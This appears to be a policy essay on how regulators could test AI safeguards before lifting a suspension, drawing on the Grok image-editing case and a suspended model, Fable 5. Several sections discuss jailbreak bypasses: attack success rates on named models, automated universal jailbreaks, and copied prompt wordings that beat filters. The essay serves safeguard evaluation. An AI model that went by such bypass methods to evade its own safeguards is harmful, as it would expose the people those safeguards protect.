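The acceptable failure rate for a filter depends on how many attempts to misuse the feature it will face. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. A filter with a 1 percent failure rate would still have let 18,000 of them through. The provider can estimate the number of attempts from its own records, and the authority should ask for that figure before it sets a limit.

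The Reuters tests of Grok show that a small sample can establish little about whether a feature has improved. Reporters got sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, a fall from 82 to 67 percent. If Grok had not changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about 15 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. The results are compatible with anything from an improvement of 32 percentage points to a deterioration of 3. Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round to have a good chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

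An authority deciding whether to restore Grok would not have needed to settle this. Even allowing for chance, the failure rate on those prompts in the second round was above 50 percent, which no reasonable limit would permit. The round's 43 prompts were enough to show that the feature was not ready, but proving that a feature is safe to restore takes hundreds or thousands.

### Why attackers spoil the calculation

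These calculations assume that each test is an independent random draw from the requests the feature will later receive. This is fair for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to people who ask in good faith, but not when users look for weaknesses.

Suppose one in every 1,000 wordings of a request gets past the image editor's filter. An inspector who tries 300 wordings at random has about a 74 percent chance of finding none that works. After the editor returns, one determined user finds such a wording and posts it on a forum. The next day 20,000 people copy it, and nearly all of them succeed. The inspector's estimate was correct only for wordings chosen at random, and these users copied one that was already known to work.

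Attackers can also keep trying until a safeguard fails. In November 2026, a single attempt to break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance on Gemini 4 Neon, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, against the best-defended systems.

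An authority needs a large random sample to estimate how often ordinary users will get a harmful result, and a search by skilled testers to estimate how much work a determined person would need to get one. MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, measures something similar by sending a model 1,200 prompts with and without jailbreaks and reporting the difference between the two scores.

### From test results to a decision

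The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers take five steps: state what each safeguard must prevent and which attackers it must stop, describe the safeguards, gather evidence with outside help, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. A suspension order could use the same steps, except that the authority would set the requirement in the first step and make the decision in the last.

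The last step is the hardest, because a failure rate alone does not show whether a feature is safe enough. A safety case is meant to show this through a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example that the institute wrote with several research groups in 2025. A hypothetical developer has testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the result in a model of how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate, for instance by paying people who report new jailbreaks.

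Here is how this could work as a lifting condition, using invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a chatbot for a cyberattack, and testers find that a bypass takes 40 hours. If 95 percent of those people would give up first, 50 will get through. That is below the authority's limit of 100, so the chatbot can return. Then somebody publishes a bypass that takes two hours, and only 60 percent would now give up. The estimate rises to 400, so the provider must repair the safeguards at once or switch the feature off.

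Nobody really knows how many attackers give up after 40 hours, and a provider could choose a convenient figure. But the guess would be in writing, so officials could challenge it or check whether a more pessimistic figure changes the answer. Many decisions are now made without a written estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' own safety policies sometimes have no numerical thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges that thresholds for cyber risks can be difficult to set and evaluate.

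### Who bears the burden of proof

There are good reasons to make the provider prove that its feature is safe. The provider has the logs, the engineers and full access to the model, and it loses money while the feature stays off. This rule would also match what developers are supposed to do before a release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for company safety policies that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the template, a developer proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty.

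The rule becomes unfair when the authority had little evidence for the suspension. The American government published no evidence that Amazon's bypass made Fable 5 dangerous. If officials can suspend a product on a suspicion and then make the provider disprove every danger they can imagine, an order based on little evidence lasts as long as a well-supported one.

Dividing the burden of proof would avoid most of this. The authority should have to describe the fault and the test for a repair, within days if the case is urgent, and the provider should have to pass the test. If the authority cannot say what it wants repaired, it should lift the order. This would have helped Anthropic in June 2026 but not X, because the fault in Grok was obvious and easy to test.

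### How much the test should cover

Testing only the reported technique gives the provider a task it can finish, but the authority learns very little about how the feature would handle the next technique. The classifier that Anthropic trained on Amazon's method is an example. The review of the 737 MAX, by contrast, covered the whole control system and found a fault that had not caused either crash. For most AI features, testing beyond the reported technique is worth the extra time.

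A class of failures still needs a clear boundary. Testers can work with "undressing a real person in a photograph", but "misuse" is too vague. Anthropic published a helpful example in July 2026, when it listed what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The classifiers should stop the model from writing code that exploits a weakness and from finding weaknesses that other widely available models can't find, but they don't have to stop it from finding easy ones. Similarly, before testing Grok, somebody would have to decide whether a picture of a woman in a leotard counts as a failure.

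The test must also cover every route to the feature. People could reach Grok's image editing through its public account, the chat inside X, a separate app and a website, and the safeguards differed. If an inspector divides 300 requests equally among the four routes, each gets only 75. Finding no failures in those 75 is evidence that the route's failure rate is below about 4 percent. If all four routes use the same filter, the inspector can combine the results to support a lower limit. The provider could save time by putting one filter at the point where the system creates the image and giving the inspector documents that prove the filter is there.

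### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A provider could pass any of these tests by refusing every request, so the authority also needs to measure false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

False positives can greatly outnumber real catches, because most users are harmless. If 100 of a million coding requests come from attackers, a classifier that blocks 99 percent of those and only 1 percent of the rest will stop 99 attacks and almost 10,000 legitimate requests. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure includes correct blocks and predates the stricter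 classifier that ended the suspension.

The tolerable number of false positives depends on what people lose when a legitimate request is refused. An image editor that won't alter any photo of a person stops someone from adding a hat to a holiday picture, while a model that won't help a hospital's engineer fix a security flaw leaves the hospital open to attack. In security work, an overly strict filter can therefore reduce safety, and the authority should count that harm as well as the attacks the filter prevents.

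### A standard of zero failures

American officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 could return only if nobody could jailbreak it, according to Wired reporting relayed in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026). There is a real argument for this condition, because a low average failure rate is little comfort if a single jailbreak could help someone build a biological weapon.

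But no finite number of tests can prove that a failure rate is zero, and no known model would meet that standard. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported in December 2025 that the AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Anthropic itself says that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A zero-failure condition is therefore a permanent ban in practice, and rival models that remain on sale would fail it too. A government that believes a model is too dangerous to release should say so and defend the ban openly.

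The institute also found that its testers needed much longer to find a universal jailbreak, which had once taken them minutes. An authority can set a demanding standard for how hard such a jailbreak must be to find and how quickly the provider must fix a bypass. It can combine these with limits on who may use the most dangerous abilities, as the staged return of Mythos 5 did.

### What other models already allow

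Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that weaker models could do what Amazon's bypass had made it do. This is a good argument when the harm depends on a rare ability, because removing one model does not stop an attacker who can get the same help from another.

The argument holds only for a short time, though. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent models with publicly available weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In FAR.AI's tests, unskilled attackers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. If every provider may compare itself with the least protected model available, one careless company can lower the standard for all the others within months.

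The argument also fails for harms that don't require a rare ability. Apps could undress people in photographs before Grok did, but Grok still created new victims by making the abuse free and public. It would be fairer to compare safeguards, and Grok would have failed that comparison because rival chatbots refused Reuters' requests. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards takes this approach by including only defences that some developers already use in their products.

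### The proposed scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon and other companies after Fable 5's suspension covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, for critical. Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on the sum of scores for four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If the answer is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0.
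- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software weakness scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public method gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

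The total sets the minimum level, but reviewers can assign a higher one, for example if the provider has no quick repair. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before anyone else did would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

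If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, Amazon's bypass would also be a CJS-0, since every model tried could produce the same results. Under the scale, the government would then have had a clear reason not to suspend Fable 5. This could be evidence that the scale works, or it could be a reason to distrust the scale, since the company whose product was suspended wrote its first draft.

Anthropic announced its proposed scale on 30 June, and SecurityBrief UK reported on the draft three days later. Anthropic asked for criticism and invited researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. It is modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software weaknesses. No government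 is reported to have made either scale a condition for lifting a suspension.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of software scoring, including that severity and likelihood are different. Security teams that rely on CVSS alone can spend their time on weaknesses that sound alarming but that nobody exploits, so the industry later added a separate estimate of how likely an attack is. Anthropic's draft adds the two together. A severe technique that one researcher keeps secret therefore scores lower than it would if she published it, which may give a provider a reason to discourage publication.

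The companies have a reasonable case for writing the first draft of the scale. They see more jailbreaks than anyone else, and officials had no scale when they needed one. The companies' interests also differ, since Amazon reported the bypass that got Anthropic's models suspended.

But developers already have a lot of control over how they handle reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Gleave), co-written by the head of FAR.AI, says that companies listen to researchers but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that the company did not answer his emails and that the ways around its safeguards he had described in July still worked. A scale would not solve this problem if the company that receives a report also scores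 it.

Governments could keep the four criteria but have someone else do the scoring. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would go further by having federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, and by having independent examiners work inside the companies. For a suspension, the authority would at least need to set the scoring rules before it knew which company they would help.

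### Who is able to run the test

Some tests require far more skill than others. Any data protection authority could have a few staff members test an image editor on phones, using their own photographs. Testing whether a model can find unknown weaknesses in software requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* adds that only governments can run some national security tests, because those tests depend on very sensitive knowledge.

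Britain recruited experts by offering unusually high government salaries and hiring quickly. According to a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission's AI Office could lose talent to its British counterpart if it recruits in the usual way. An authority without experts will tend to rely on the provider's documents, whatever standard its order sets.

Expert testers may not be independent. The AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation with developers, who could restrict its access if they disliked its findings. CAISI, the American body that tested Fable 5, is part of the department that suspended and then restored the model. A private auditor depends on the provider for its fee. Publishing the results would reduce all three problems, because other experts could see when a conclusion did not follow from the tests.

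The United States, by contrast, decided not to publish its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the framework in August 2026. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for the same reason, but it publishes its methods and every result.

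Smaller authorities could also share the testing. The British and American institutes have jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had to decide within two weeks of one another whether Grok was fit to return. They could have agreed on one list of forbidden edits, had a team in each capital send 300 requests through every version of Grok, and compared the results before any country restored access.
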